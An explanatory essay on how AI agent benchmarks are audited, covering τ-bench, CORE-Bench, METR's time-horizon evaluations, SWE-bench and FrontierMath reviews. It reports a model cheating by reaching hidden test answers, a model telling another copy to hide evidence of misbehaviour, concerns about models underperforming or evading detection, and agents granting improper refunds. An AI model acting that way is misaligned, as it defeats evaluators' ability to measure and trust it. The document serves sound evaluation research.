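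Kirgis and colleagues have a better example in their own work on τ-bench. They looked for airline tasks with success rates below 5% across all agents, and for higher relative failure rates among the more capable agents. These patterns helped them write their rubric. They then had language models apply it, checked each question by hand, and found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Across 13 agents, the average share of tasks that an agent solved in all five attempts was 20.8% on the full set and 40.0% on the 25 sound tasks. These averages imply a rate of about 1.6% on the faulty half, so evaluators could have learned almost nothing from those tasks about what the agents could reliably do.

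The search worked because better agents should normally fail less often. An expert supplied that expectation, but once she had stated it, a short program could find the tasks that violated it. This is a problem for the argument from recognition, because experts may well notice oddities before they can explain them and still be able to write down what they noticed soon afterwards.

Investigating only surprising scores can also bias the corrections. All eight of the regraded CORE-Bench tasks went from fail to pass. Evaluators who read transcripts mainly when a score disappoints them will find the faults that lower scores and miss those that raise them. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) returns to CORE-Bench and argues against simply retiring a benchmark once agents score near the top, partly because researchers can still study whether the agents took shortcuts.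 A checklist has an advantage here because it can require someone to read a sample of passes even when the score is expected.

### What the neonatal nurses knew

The best evidence that tacit skill can be written down comes from nursing. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter (1993) interviewed experienced nurses who cared for premature babies. The nurses could sometimes tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how, and put it down to intuition or experience.

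Crandall and Getchell-Reiter used the critical decision method, which grew out of Klein's work with firefighters. The interviewer asks the expert about one real incident instead of general rules, and goes back over it several times, asking what the expert saw at each point and what it meant to her. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter recorded specific cues from the nurses' accounts, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature. A few were the reverse of the signs in adults. Adults with an infection tend to become more irritable, for example, while premature babies become less so. If a baby had cried every time a nurse weighed it and one day did not, an experienced nurse would worry.

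The nurses had no explanation ready, but they could produce much of one when asked the right questions. This is a strong reason not to assume that an expert who offers no explanation has nothing to write down. An evaluation team could interview its own experts in the same way, taking one caught fault at a time and asking what they had expected to see.

The written cue "less irritable than usual" is still useful only to someone who knows how this baby usually behaves, and the nurse who has weighed the baby every day knows that better than a newcomer with a list. For an AI evaluation, the team can write down more of this background, such as the scores of earlier models and the typical length of their runs, so that a newcomer has something to compare a result with.

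The interviews are also limited as evidence of accuracy. People remember when their suspicions proved right, and we can't tell from the interviews how often the nurses worried about a healthy baby. A newcomer who learns the cues also may not use them as well as the nurses did. Klein later accepted, writing with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, that intuition deserves trust only where conditions are regular enough to learn from and people find out whether they were right.

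### Faults that appear with stronger models

Interviews can only capture what experts have already learned. Defenders of judgment can therefore fall back on the claim that each new generation of models will produce faults no expert has seen. Kirgis and colleagues similarly argue that even the most rigorous evaluators can't foresee every shortcut an agent will find.

CORE-Bench gives some support to the case for trained judgment. When Kapoor and his colleagues built the benchmark, the best agents scored about 20%, and few grading errors were visible. The team had run each task three times and accepted numeric answers within a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of another run 95% of the time. By the standard formula, three runs give an interval of about five standard deviations on either side of the average, so if all three produce exactly the same number, the standard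 deviation is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. An agent could then reproduce the paper correctly and fail because its computer had rounded the last decimal place differently. In other cases, Opus 4.5 used a correct method that the team hadn't expected, and the grader marked it wrong. Weaker agents had seldom got far enough for either problem to matter.

The effect of the scaffold also depended on the model. Claude Code raised Sonnet 4's score from 33% to 47% and Sonnet 4.5's from 44% to 62%, but Opus 4.1 scored almost ten points higher with CORE-Agent. A rule to use the developer's own scaffold would have helped three of these four models and hurt the other. Kapoor was unsure why. He suggested that Anthropic might have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that detailed instructions written for weaker models might hinder stronger ones.

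Checklist supporters can answer that these were new instances of familiar kinds of fault. METR had already warned in its 2024 guidelines about tasks that depend on web services that close, and rejecting a valid alternative answer is a standard category in benchmark audits. Kapoor's own advice would also fit on a checklist. He recommends checking the last unsolved tasks by hand, since automated grading had been adequate for up to about 80% of the benchmark but not for the rest. But evaluators need a strong agent's answers to make that check, so the checklist would have to include repeating it whenever a stronger model arrives.

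### GPT-5.6 Sol and the choice of score

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is a harder case for the checklist view. It gave very different time horizons depending on how METR scored the model's cheating. A time horizon measures task difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours, and usually finishes much sooner than a person.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators begin by estimating how long each task takes a human expert, in most cases by paying people to attempt it. They run the agent six times on each task and fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the length of the task. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, the curve has the form

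p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β.

The left side is the odds of success, and β sets how quickly those odds fall as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are even, so h is the 50% time horizon.

METR found that Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. Sol sometimes obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer when it was supposed to solve the task. The table repeats METR's three estimates and adds an illustrative last column that assumes β = 1 throughout.

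| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Chance of success on a 16-hour task if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| count as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 41% |
| dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 82% |
| count as successes | over 270 hours | not published | over 94% |

The first and last horizons differ by a factor of about 24. METR (2026) had earlier put the usual error in its time horizons at about a factor of two in each direction, and larger for recent models. The gap is so wide partly because the suite has few long tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. If a model passes most of the long tasks, its chance of success falls to 50% only at a task length beyond any in the suite, so METR has to extrapolate. For this reason, METR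 considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable.

Sol's cheating is weak evidence that new models defeat written lists, because it was not a new kind of fault. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist already covers whether the agent can reach the answers or exploit the grader. METR also has a regular procedure for finding cheating. It flags suspicious runs with keyword searches, language models and manual checks, and several people then review them.

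Scoring was more difficult. METR also had a written rule for that, and it gave a believable result of 11.3 hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, that was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. A newcomer following the rule could have reported that number and stopped there. METR calculated the alternatives and endorsed none of the results.

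It had good reason to, since nobody knows whether a model that cheats on a long task could have done it honestly. A fixed scoring rule does little harm when a model cheats only occasionally, because the choice of scoring hardly affects the result. Sol cheated often enough for that choice to matter.

Supporters of checklists can turn METR's decision into a checklist item. Evaluators would calculate the score under each defensible treatment of the disputed runs, and if the scores differed by more than the usual error, they would not publish a single figure as the result. Someone with no feel for transcripts could follow that rule. It could also have been written before Sol was evaluated, since statisticians have long advised checking whether a conclusion holds under different assumptions.

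But the item would not have led METR to its next conclusion, that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art. METR based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Deciding how much to rely on such evidence when the main measurement has failed is the best example in this case of a judgment that nobody has reduced to a rule.

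METR's reading of the evidence is also hard for outsiders to check. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR says it did not change its conclusions because of that review. Readers can recalculate the effect of a scoring rule if they have the data, but here they have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence that came partly from OpenAI, whose model it was testing.

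## The case for a written procedure with a human verdict

Under the middle view, a team writes down where to look for faults, what to record about each run and how to check the labels it gives to runs. People who know the evaluation then decide what the findings mean for the score. Newcomers can carry out much of the written procedure, and its items don't have to settle every hard case in advance.

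The fullest version of this approach is the guide to log analysis by Dubois and colleagues, who come from AISI, METR, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several other organisations. They gathered common practice into seven steps because most of what evaluators knew was scattered across blog posts and internal reports. Evaluators do much of the searching with scanners, which are automated methods for finding a particular pattern in transcripts. Dubois and colleagues say that scanners built on language models work best with human oversight.

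### Seven steps

The guide's running example is the unexpectedly low Cybench score described earlier. The team had run each of the 40 tasks ten times, with up to 2.5 million tokens per run and unlimited flag submissions, so a tight budget was unlikely to explain the score. The last column of the table lists decisions that the written steps leave to a person.

| Step | What the team did | What someone still had to decide |
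|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the purpose | Set out to check whether the scores were valid | Which doubts were worth the time |
| 2. Prepare a database of logs | Removed empty and incomplete runs | Whether an incomplete run was itself a finding |
| 3. Explore the logs | Read low-scoring runs and searched for keywords | Which runs to open, and what looked odd |
| 4. Refine the question | Narrowed it to whether agents were refusing | Which explanation to pursue |
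| 5. Develop a scanner | Wrote a four-level refusal rubric for a language model | Where one level ends and the next begins |
| 6. Validate the scanner | Compared its labels with a researcher's | What the right label was |
| 7. Use the results | Counted refusals for each model | Whether to keep, drop or rerun the affected runs |

Even cleaning the database takes some thought. If a provider's safety filter cuts an agent off, the log may show an incomplete run. An evaluator studying refusals would then lose some of them by removing incomplete runs. Dubois and colleagues say only that whether to remove them depends on the goals of the analysis.

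For the exploration step, they recommend reading some transcripts in full and only the beginning and end of others. They also describe the runs most worth opening, including:

- successes that took suspiciously few steps, because the agent may have found a shortcut
- runs that came close to a limit on messages, which may point to faulty tools or a badly designed task
- cases where the agent solved hard tasks and failed easier ones
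- scores just above or just below the pass mark

A short program could find most of these runs, but someone has to know how long a legitimate solution takes to decide what counts as "suspiciously few." Runs chosen because they look odd can't show how common a fault is, so the guide then uses a scanner to count the fault across all the transcripts.

The team's scanner was a language model given definitions of four levels of refusal. An agent showed no refusal if it earnestly tried to solve the task, and partial refusal if it balked but still made meaningful progress. Indirect refusal meant avoiding the task without openly refusing, and critical refusal meant refusing persistently and never attempting it. The scanner read whole transcripts because agents sometimes refuse at first and comply later. The team tried it on ten transcripts and then on ten more. They found that it sometimes continued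 the hacking exercise instead of grading it, and they rewrote the prompt.

A researcher then labelled a validation set by hand. The team thought one person was enough because refusal is fairly objective. For subjective qualities such as tone, Dubois and colleagues recommend several raters, ideally people who haven't seen the scanner's output.

The scanner agreed almost perfectly with the researcher's labels. The team only widened the definition of indirect refusal after reviewing those results, so that it also covered agents that gave up and called the task unsolvable. The high agreement had shown that the scanner and the researcher applied the definition the same way, but not that the definition was good. This is probably the guide's best argument for keeping a person involved even after the scanner reaches high agreement.

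The wider definition has its own weakness, since an agent that calls a task unsolvable may be right. AISI once set an impossible task by mistake, and under the wider definition an agent that had said so and stopped would count as refusing. The transcript may not show whether the task was possible, so someone who knows the environment has to start it and check.

The example ends with refusal counts and gives no corrected Cybench score, so it shows how to find a cause better than how to reach a verdict. Dubois and colleagues also did not compare evaluators who followed the seven steps with those who worked in their own way. They acknowledge that much of the guide's knowledge comes from informal experiments and anecdotal experience, and they list basic open questions, such as how many transcripts people need to label and how much a scanner's output varies between runs on the same logs.

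### Four principles

Kirgis and colleagues offer four principles instead of a sequence of steps, and pay more attention to how much evidence a conclusion needs.

They begin with the purpose. An evaluator may want to know whether a score reflects the agent's ability, whether that ability will carry over to real use, or whether the agent did anything dangerous during the task. These questions require different standards of proof. If she is looking for coding agents that delete databases, her search should miss as few cases as possible, even if it raises many false alarms, because such events are rare and a person can easily confirm each one. False alarms matter as much as misses if she wants to claim that some behaviour causes failure.

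Next, she checks that the logs contain the information needed to answer the question. Whether an agent cheated often depends on what it was allowed to do, so a reader without the full instructions often can't tell.

Kirgis and colleagues compare the procedure to a funnel. The evaluator starts with a general question, reads transcripts to see what could mislead her, and narrows the question to a set of necessary and sufficient conditions. Then she writes a rubric and has people check the labels, which they should do whenever possible on transcripts that nobody used to refine the rubric. Dubois and colleagues checked their revised definition against the validation set that had prompted the revision, which is a weaker test.

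Finally, she compares the labels with the results, starting with how often each label occurs among passes and among failures. If nearly all the cheating occurs in runs that failed anyway, it has hardly inflated the score. If a label for a type of failure is more common in successful runs than in failed ones, the rubric may be faulty.

To measure how strongly a behaviour goes with success, she can calculate a risk ratio:

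risk ratio = (success rate of runs with the label) / (success rate of runs without it).

In an invented example, 40 runs contain a tool error and 10 of them succeed, while 60 runs contain none and 30 succeed. The success rates are 25% and 50%, so the risk ratio is 0.5. Hard tasks may cause both the errors and the failures, so this ratio doesn't prove that tool errors halved the success rate. Kirgis and colleagues recommend statistical controls for task and model, and they warn against causal claims without an experiment or something close to one. An evaluator could run such an experiment by fixing the tool and rerunning the tasks.

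### The airline audit

Kirgis and colleagues applied the principles in the audit of τ-bench's airline section described earlier, starting with tasks that showed suspicious patterns of failure. The 13 models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Using the rubric, GPT-5 flagged 35 of the 50 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33. The researchers settled on 25.

Nine of the 25 tasks had an answer key that contradicted the airline's written policy. In one, the expected solution was to cancel a basic economy ticket although the customer met none of the conditions for cancelling. In two others, the agent was supposed to issue a compensation certificate without the change or cancellation that the policy required. An agent that obeyed the policy would fail all three, which may be why some tasks were harder for better agents.

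Eight τ-bench tasks had ambiguous instructions for the separate language model that plays the customer. One set didn't specify which reservation to cancel. In other tasks, the simulated customer confused the direction of a flight or booked a new one, so the agent's conversation no longer led to the expected result.

The remaining eight had database or grading errors. One flight had conflicting dates in the reservation and the database. In two tasks, the grader rejected correct actions because data types did not match.

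Most of these verdicts need patience more than expertise, since anyone can see that two dates differ. But ambiguity is a matter of degree, and a stricter reader might expect a good clerk to ask which reservation the customer means. A team at Amazon checked the same tasks by hand, and its list overlapped heavily with this one but wasn't identical.

In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer has instructions to push for something the policy forbids. Kirgis and colleagues also used the same transcripts to count how often the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. A company choosing a customer service agent would want to know that, but the pass rate doesn't show it.

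### What excluding tasks can show

Excluding the 25 faulty tasks nearly doubled the average score, from 20.8% to 40.0%. The score counts only tasks solved in all five attempts, so small faults can lower it a lot. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt at a task would succeed in all five only 59% of the time. If an ambiguous instruction causes the simulated customer to make a mistake in one of the five attempts, the agent gets no credit for that task.

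Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the original benchmark under-elicited the agents' ability by about half. Excluding the 25 faulty tasks shows that they pulled the published average down a long way, but it doesn't show how the agents would have done on repaired versions. The average over the full set would have been about 20% if the agents had still failed all 25 after repair, and 70% if they had solved them every time. The 40% figure is right for the full set only if the repaired tasks would have been about as hard as the sound ones. Each agent's new score also rests on only the other 25 tasks, so each task accounts for four percentage points.

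It also matters whether an audit checks passes as well as failures. Removing the tasks that agents fail most often would raise the average on any benchmark, even one with no faulty tasks. Kirgis and colleagues avoided the worst form of this error by requiring a specific fault in each task, not just a low score. But the first step of their rubric excludes every run that passed, so the audit could not find undeserved passes. That omission is serious on this benchmark, because an agent that did nothing had passed 38% of the airline tasks in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues. Some of the 40% may therefore be undeserved.

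METR met the same problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Staff read many of the failed runs of an earlier version of the model and identified seven tasks that were ambiguous or assumed tools the agent didn't have. Without those tasks, the model's 50% time horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called the procedure "highly biased" because it had investigated only failures, and kept the lower figure as its main estimate. It also recalculated the horizon of the older GPT-5 without the seven tasks and found the same increase of about 28%, so the faults hadn't made the newer model look worse by comparison. Other evaluators could copy this more cautious use of exclusion by reporting both figures and checking whether the comparison between models changes.

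### Objections to reading logs

Kirgis and colleagues answer three objections to their approach. One is that evaluators should build better benchmarks instead, since nobody would need to read transcripts if the test were properly made. They accept this in theory but reply that nobody can foresee every shortcut.

The reply is persuasive for agents that cheat, but it fits their own case study poorly, because none of the 25 airline faults was an ingenious shortcut. A careful reviewer could have found the contradictions between the policy and the answer key by comparing the two documents before any agent ran. The logs were more necessary for catching simulated customers who strayed from their instructions, because that happened only during the conversations. A team with limited time should probably check the task files first, then read the logs for faults that appear only in a run.

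Another objection is that only outcomes matter, so an agent that reaches the goal by an unexpected route has shown ability, and evaluators shouldn't dictate its method. Kirgis and colleagues answer that people use a benchmark to predict what an agent will do elsewhere. An agent that finds the flag in a published solution may fail on a system nobody has written about. They accept that such successes show some ability, possibly an important one, but not the one the designers meant to test. The objection is stronger when the shortcut would also be available in real use, and evaluators need to know the setting to judge whether it would be.

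The last objection to log analysis is that long transcripts require AI judges with complicated rubrics, someone then has to evaluate those judges, and the money might be better spent on more runs. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a model that performs poorly as an agent can still judge transcripts competently. They also expect close reading of a few logs to be more valuable than additional runs, though they give no cost figures to support this.

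In practice, the regress stops when a person checks a sample of the judge's labels, so the weak point of the middle view is that person's accuracy. If experienced reviewers often disagree or miss faults, a human verdict at the end of the procedure adds less than its supporters hope.

### Explanations for someone else to check

A verdict depends less on a single person if she writes down her reasons. In its guidelines for eliciting a model's full ability, METR (2024) recommended that evaluators read every test run that scored below the maximum and describe why the agent failed. A third party can then read the transcripts and confirm, for each run counted as a failure, that a summary exists and that the failure is not what METR calls spurious, meaning one with an easy and general fix.

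The reviewer also checks that the evaluators had a good reason not to fix the failure. For example, they may have tried and failed to fix it on the development tasks, or it may never have appeared there. They can also leave a failure unfixed if it remained after they had dealt with the five biggest causes of failure in development. These reasons concern what the evaluators did, so an outsider can check them without having run the evaluation. Judging whether an explanation of the failure is correct is harder, but checking one against a transcript is still easier than finding it.

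METR worried that people might use their discretion to make a dangerous model look weak, so it set tighter rules for verdicts that lower a score. Evaluators may exclude or rerun spurious failures, but if the total score is significantly lower afterwards, METR treats that as evidence of gaming. If a pass looks undeserved, they may change the task and rerun it only if the code has a clear bug or new human attempts show that the task has become significantly easier. To exclude a task because the model memorised the answer, they need specific evidence, such as long verbatim quotations from a known solution, and not just a surprisingly high score.

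METR also proposed ways to test the whole procedure, including the human part. Evaluators could apply it to a model whose abilities they already know and see whether the score is reasonable. They could also use a password-locked model, which developers have trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. If the procedure works, the model should get the same final score with or without the password. Another team could later try to improve the score substantially, to see whether the first team had missed an easy fix. Tests like these would be better evidence about the middle view than another worked example, because they compare the verdict with something known independently.

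The requirement for written explanations covers failures but not passes, so a pass that relied on a leaked answer could go unexplained. By the time of the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, METR was looking for cheating as well. An AI monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and METR's staff read those runs and upheld 14 of the flags. Counting those 14 runs, about 4% of the total, as failures lowered the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. METR published both estimates, so readers who disagree with its verdicts can see how much they changed the result.

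### Facts that only the developer knows

Even with every transcript and explanation, an outside reviewer can't observe whether the developer trained the model to hide its reasoning, or whether the developer's engineers have a tool that would double the model's score. METR addressed this by sending the developer written questions.

METR first used what it called an assurance checklist in its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5. METR reported in *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that OpenAI's answers to it made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, wrote in an online discussion that METR had redacted the checklist's specific language from the published evaluation report, but that none of the redactions affected the report's conclusions.

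For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR published a summary of the answers. The table gives four of the five assumptions that it listed.

| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI told METR |
|---|---|
| Training had not given the model a reason to mislead the evaluation | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
| The model was not suddenly much better at deliberately underperforming or tampering | The measured abilities fitted the trend in training compute, and OpenAI saw no particular reason to think the reasoning was harder to monitor |
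| OpenAI's own evidence agreed with METR's results | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted the core results, and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically |
| The model had no unusually easy way to sabotage safety or security work at OpenAI | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety work, or let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight |

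This checklist has a different purpose from the 43-item list for benchmarks. Nobody at METR could have answered its questions by reading a transcript more closely. From the items, the developer can see which facts the evaluators' conclusion depends on, and if an answer later turns out to be false, everyone can see which part of the argument fails. But METR assumed the answers were true without verifying them, and it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

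The evaluation's timetable also shows how easily such a list can miss something. METR sent the questions on 5 November and received answers to the most critical ones on 10 November. Two days later, it learned that a bug might have affected the version of the model it was testing, and that it should ideally rerun the evaluations. It did, and based its main results on runs made after the notice. Reading the logs would not necessarily have revealed the bug, and METR depended on OpenAI to mention it.

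METR later developed a longer set of questions for its Frontier Risk Report, a wider study of the risks from AI agents. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the study's sources include six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenge tasks, and information from AI companies about their internal use of agents. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol that month, OpenAI gave updated answers to key claims from the questionnaire. It also told METR about internal incidents, including some in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

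METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared such incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR added that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, since it might only have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that evaluators can't tell from pre-release testing whether a model behaves better or just hides its faults better, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

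## How reliably experienced reviewers catch faults

The case for trained judgment depends on experienced people detecting faults reliably, and so does the middle view, because it leaves the verdict to them. Firefighters and nurses can be very good at noticing trouble, but professionals in some other fields are just as confident and often wrong.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree when they began working together, because Klein had spent much of his career studying experts who succeed and Kahneman had run experiments in which people's intuitions were wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The setting must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the person must have had a proper chance to learn them through practice and good feedback. A fire commander can learn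 to recognise the signs that a burning building usually gives before it collapses. A trader can't learn to predict a share price from public information, because the price already reflects it.

Feeling certain does not make a judgment reliable when these conditions are missing. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt he could tell how well each one would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt as sure about each new candidate. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how well the evidence fits together, even if the evidence is poor. An evaluator who finds a neat explanation for a low score will probably feel sure of it whether or not it is right.

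Evaluators' work partly meets the condition of regularity. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found that experts do better with stable material than with material that changes. A task's instructions and tests stay the same until someone edits them, but agents change with every release. Evaluators therefore have a better chance of learning to spot a faulty answer key than a new kind of shortcut by an agent.

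The feedback they get is worse, because they learn about their false alarms but not about the faults they miss. If a reviewer thinks a run failed because a program was missing, she can install the program, rerun the task and soon know whether she was right. If she sees nothing wrong in a transcript, the result goes into the score and usually nobody looks at it again.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he infected them himself. An evaluator who expects a new model to do well can confirm her own hunch in a similar way. She keeps finding and fixing faults until the score reaches the level she expected, then takes that score as a sign that she has found them all.

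Kahneman and Klein also note that professionals are often expert in only part of their work. Financial auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well but signs of fraud badly. An evaluator may likewise be good at spotting a broken environment but poor at spotting a test that is too lenient. The best way to find out whether this happens is to look at cases where someone rechecked experienced reviewers' work, and SWE-bench has the longest series of such cases.

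### Three rounds of review on SWE-bench

SWE-bench tasks come from the history of open-source software projects. The agent receives a report of a problem and the code as it stood at the time, and has to write a fix. The agent succeeds if its fix passes hidden tests that came with the project's own fix.

In 2024, OpenAI had 93 software developers experienced in Python screen 1,699 of these tasks. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the developers first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled. Three developers then reviewed each task separately, rating from 0 to 3 how underspecified the problem was and how far the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any one of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale or reported another major fault. This rule removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators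 chose 500 of the rest and called the set SWE-bench Verified.

The tasks that the reviewers removed clearly differed from the ones they kept. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one, which implies that it could solve only about 8% of the kind of task they removed. Scores also rose when OpenAI compared tasks of similar estimated difficulty, which suggests that the reviewers weren't simply removing the harder ones.

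By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required particular implementation details, in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention, and another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

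The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones that o3 often failed. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The 362 unaudited tasks may also contain faults. Since o3 solved them reliably, their tests probably accept at least some correct solutions, but they could also accept wrong ones.

The 2024 reviewers removed about 1,160 tasks and kept about 540. If 16% of those 540 were faulty, the reviewers missed about 88 faulty tasks. Even if every task they removed was faulty, they missed roughly 7% of the faulty tasks (88 out of 1,248). The share is higher if some removals were false alarms, which OpenAI thought likely.

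If three reviewers together miss 7% of faults, each may miss far more alone. If each independently misses a share m of the faults, all three miss the same fault with probability m³, so m would have to be about 41% for m³ to equal 7%. But if the reviewers all tend to overlook the same faults, each may miss as few as 7%. Figures on how often the three agreed would help distinguish these cases. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give them, but others could calculate them from the annotations it released. The 7% estimate also assumes that the 2026 auditors were right and used the same standard as the 2024 reviewers.

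The reviewers got this evidence of what they had missed about 18 months later, if at all, which is far too late for anyone to learn from it.

### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Pro

In the same February article, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI had checked it for contamination and found less than in SWE-bench Verified. The article doesn't mention any check of SWE-bench Pro's tests, although OpenAI had just found faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified, which it was giving up.

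OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The audit began with an automated filter, which flagged 286 tasks based on the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests. OpenAI then had two groups examine the flagged tasks in parallel.

In one group, a researcher supervised AI agents. The agents could run the tests and look through the project's code, which helped them work out whether a competent engineer could have inferred a requirement missing from the description. After several agents had examined a task, the researcher read their summaries and made the final judgment. This group found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

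The other group were experienced software engineers trained on the benchmark's goals and the types of fault. Five of them reviewed each task, forming an opinion from the description, the tests and the reference solution before looking at the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks (34.1%) broken.

The groups disagreed most about tests that check too little and let incomplete fixes pass. This was the label the engineers chose most often on 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents and their supervisor. The engineers also gave more tasks several labels. OpenAI concludes that the agent-based process was conservative. That is reasonable if the engineers were right, but nobody independently checked which group was right.

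The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the two groups agreed in 74% of cases. OpenAI's figure is a narrower measure of how often the engineers' judgments overlapped with the fault categories the agents had assigned, so it mostly concerns what was wrong with a task, not whether it was broken. The totals limit how often the groups could have agreed on whether a task was broken. If all 200 tasks in the smaller list are also in the larger one, the groups agreed on 237 of the 286 tasks (83%). If the lists overlap as little as possible, the groups agreed on only 163 (57%).

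It is also unclear how the engineers arrived at 249. OpenAI says "not broken" was not the engineers' most common label for any of the 286 flagged tasks, so presumably they considered some faults too mild to count.

Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. If one in ten of those is broken, the engineers' total rises from 34% to 40% of the benchmark. OpenAI could have mixed some of these tasks in with the flagged ones without telling the engineers. It could then have estimated how many broken tasks the filter missed and how often engineers call a task broken because they expect it to be.

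Another fault fell outside the audit's four main categories, which all concerned descriptions and tests. According to The Decoder, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June because some models were copying the correct solution from the project's commit history. OpenAI's experienced staff had looked for leaked answers in February and for bad tests later, and each time they mainly found the kind of fault they were looking for. Supporters of checklists could reasonably say that a list covering both would have helped before OpenAI made its recommendation.

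### Errors in expert mathematics problems

Mathematics should be easier to check than the clarity of a software description, since an answer is normally right or wrong and clarity is partly a matter of opinion. FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred very difficult problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, began an AI-assisted review of the problems in 2026. In a notice of 11 May in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch reported that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that it believed most of the flags were valid.

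People then reviewed the problems, and Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of the original 350 problems. Epoch corrected 135 of them and removed 12. The error rate was 38% among the 50 hardest problems and 43% among the others, so extreme difficulty doesn't seem to explain the errors.

The 42% may include minor errors, because Epoch doesn't say how many errors changed an answer. That is still very high for problems that experts had already vetted. The mathematicians knew enough to find the errors, but probably got little feedback. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. A reviewer who checks a proposed solution without solving the problem afresh can easily miss the author's mistake, and few other people will work through the problem and report it.

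### Two audits of the same airline tasks

When two teams check the same tasks independently, their agreement gives some idea of how reliable their verdicts are. Kirgis and colleagues audited the airline section of τ-bench and learned only afterward that Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon had already done so. The two teams' verdicts on the 50 tasks were as follows.

| | Amazon flagged the task | Amazon did not |
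|---|---|---|
| Kirgis and colleagues flagged it | 20 | 5 |
| Kirgis and colleagues did not | 4 | 21 |

The two teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, or 82%. Since each team flagged about half of the tasks, they would have agreed on about half by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64. This is well above chance, but lower than the 0.87 that two coders reached when they applied a fixed rubric to benchmark documents.

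Some of the disagreement looks like oversight. Tasks 45 and 46 have the same fault, an answer key that requires a certificate the airline's policy doesn't allow, but the Amazon team flagged only task 46. Other disagreements may reflect different standards. Kirgis and colleagues probably didn't overlook the four tasks that only Amazon listed. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of their two model judges, had flagged all four, and they decided after checking by hand that the tasks were sound.

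The overlap also gives an estimate of how many faulty tasks both teams missed. Kirgis and colleagues flagged 20 of Amazon's 24 tasks, or 83%. If the 25 tasks they flagged are also 83% of all the faulty tasks, the total is 30. The two lists together contain 29, so both teams missed about one. Biologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping.

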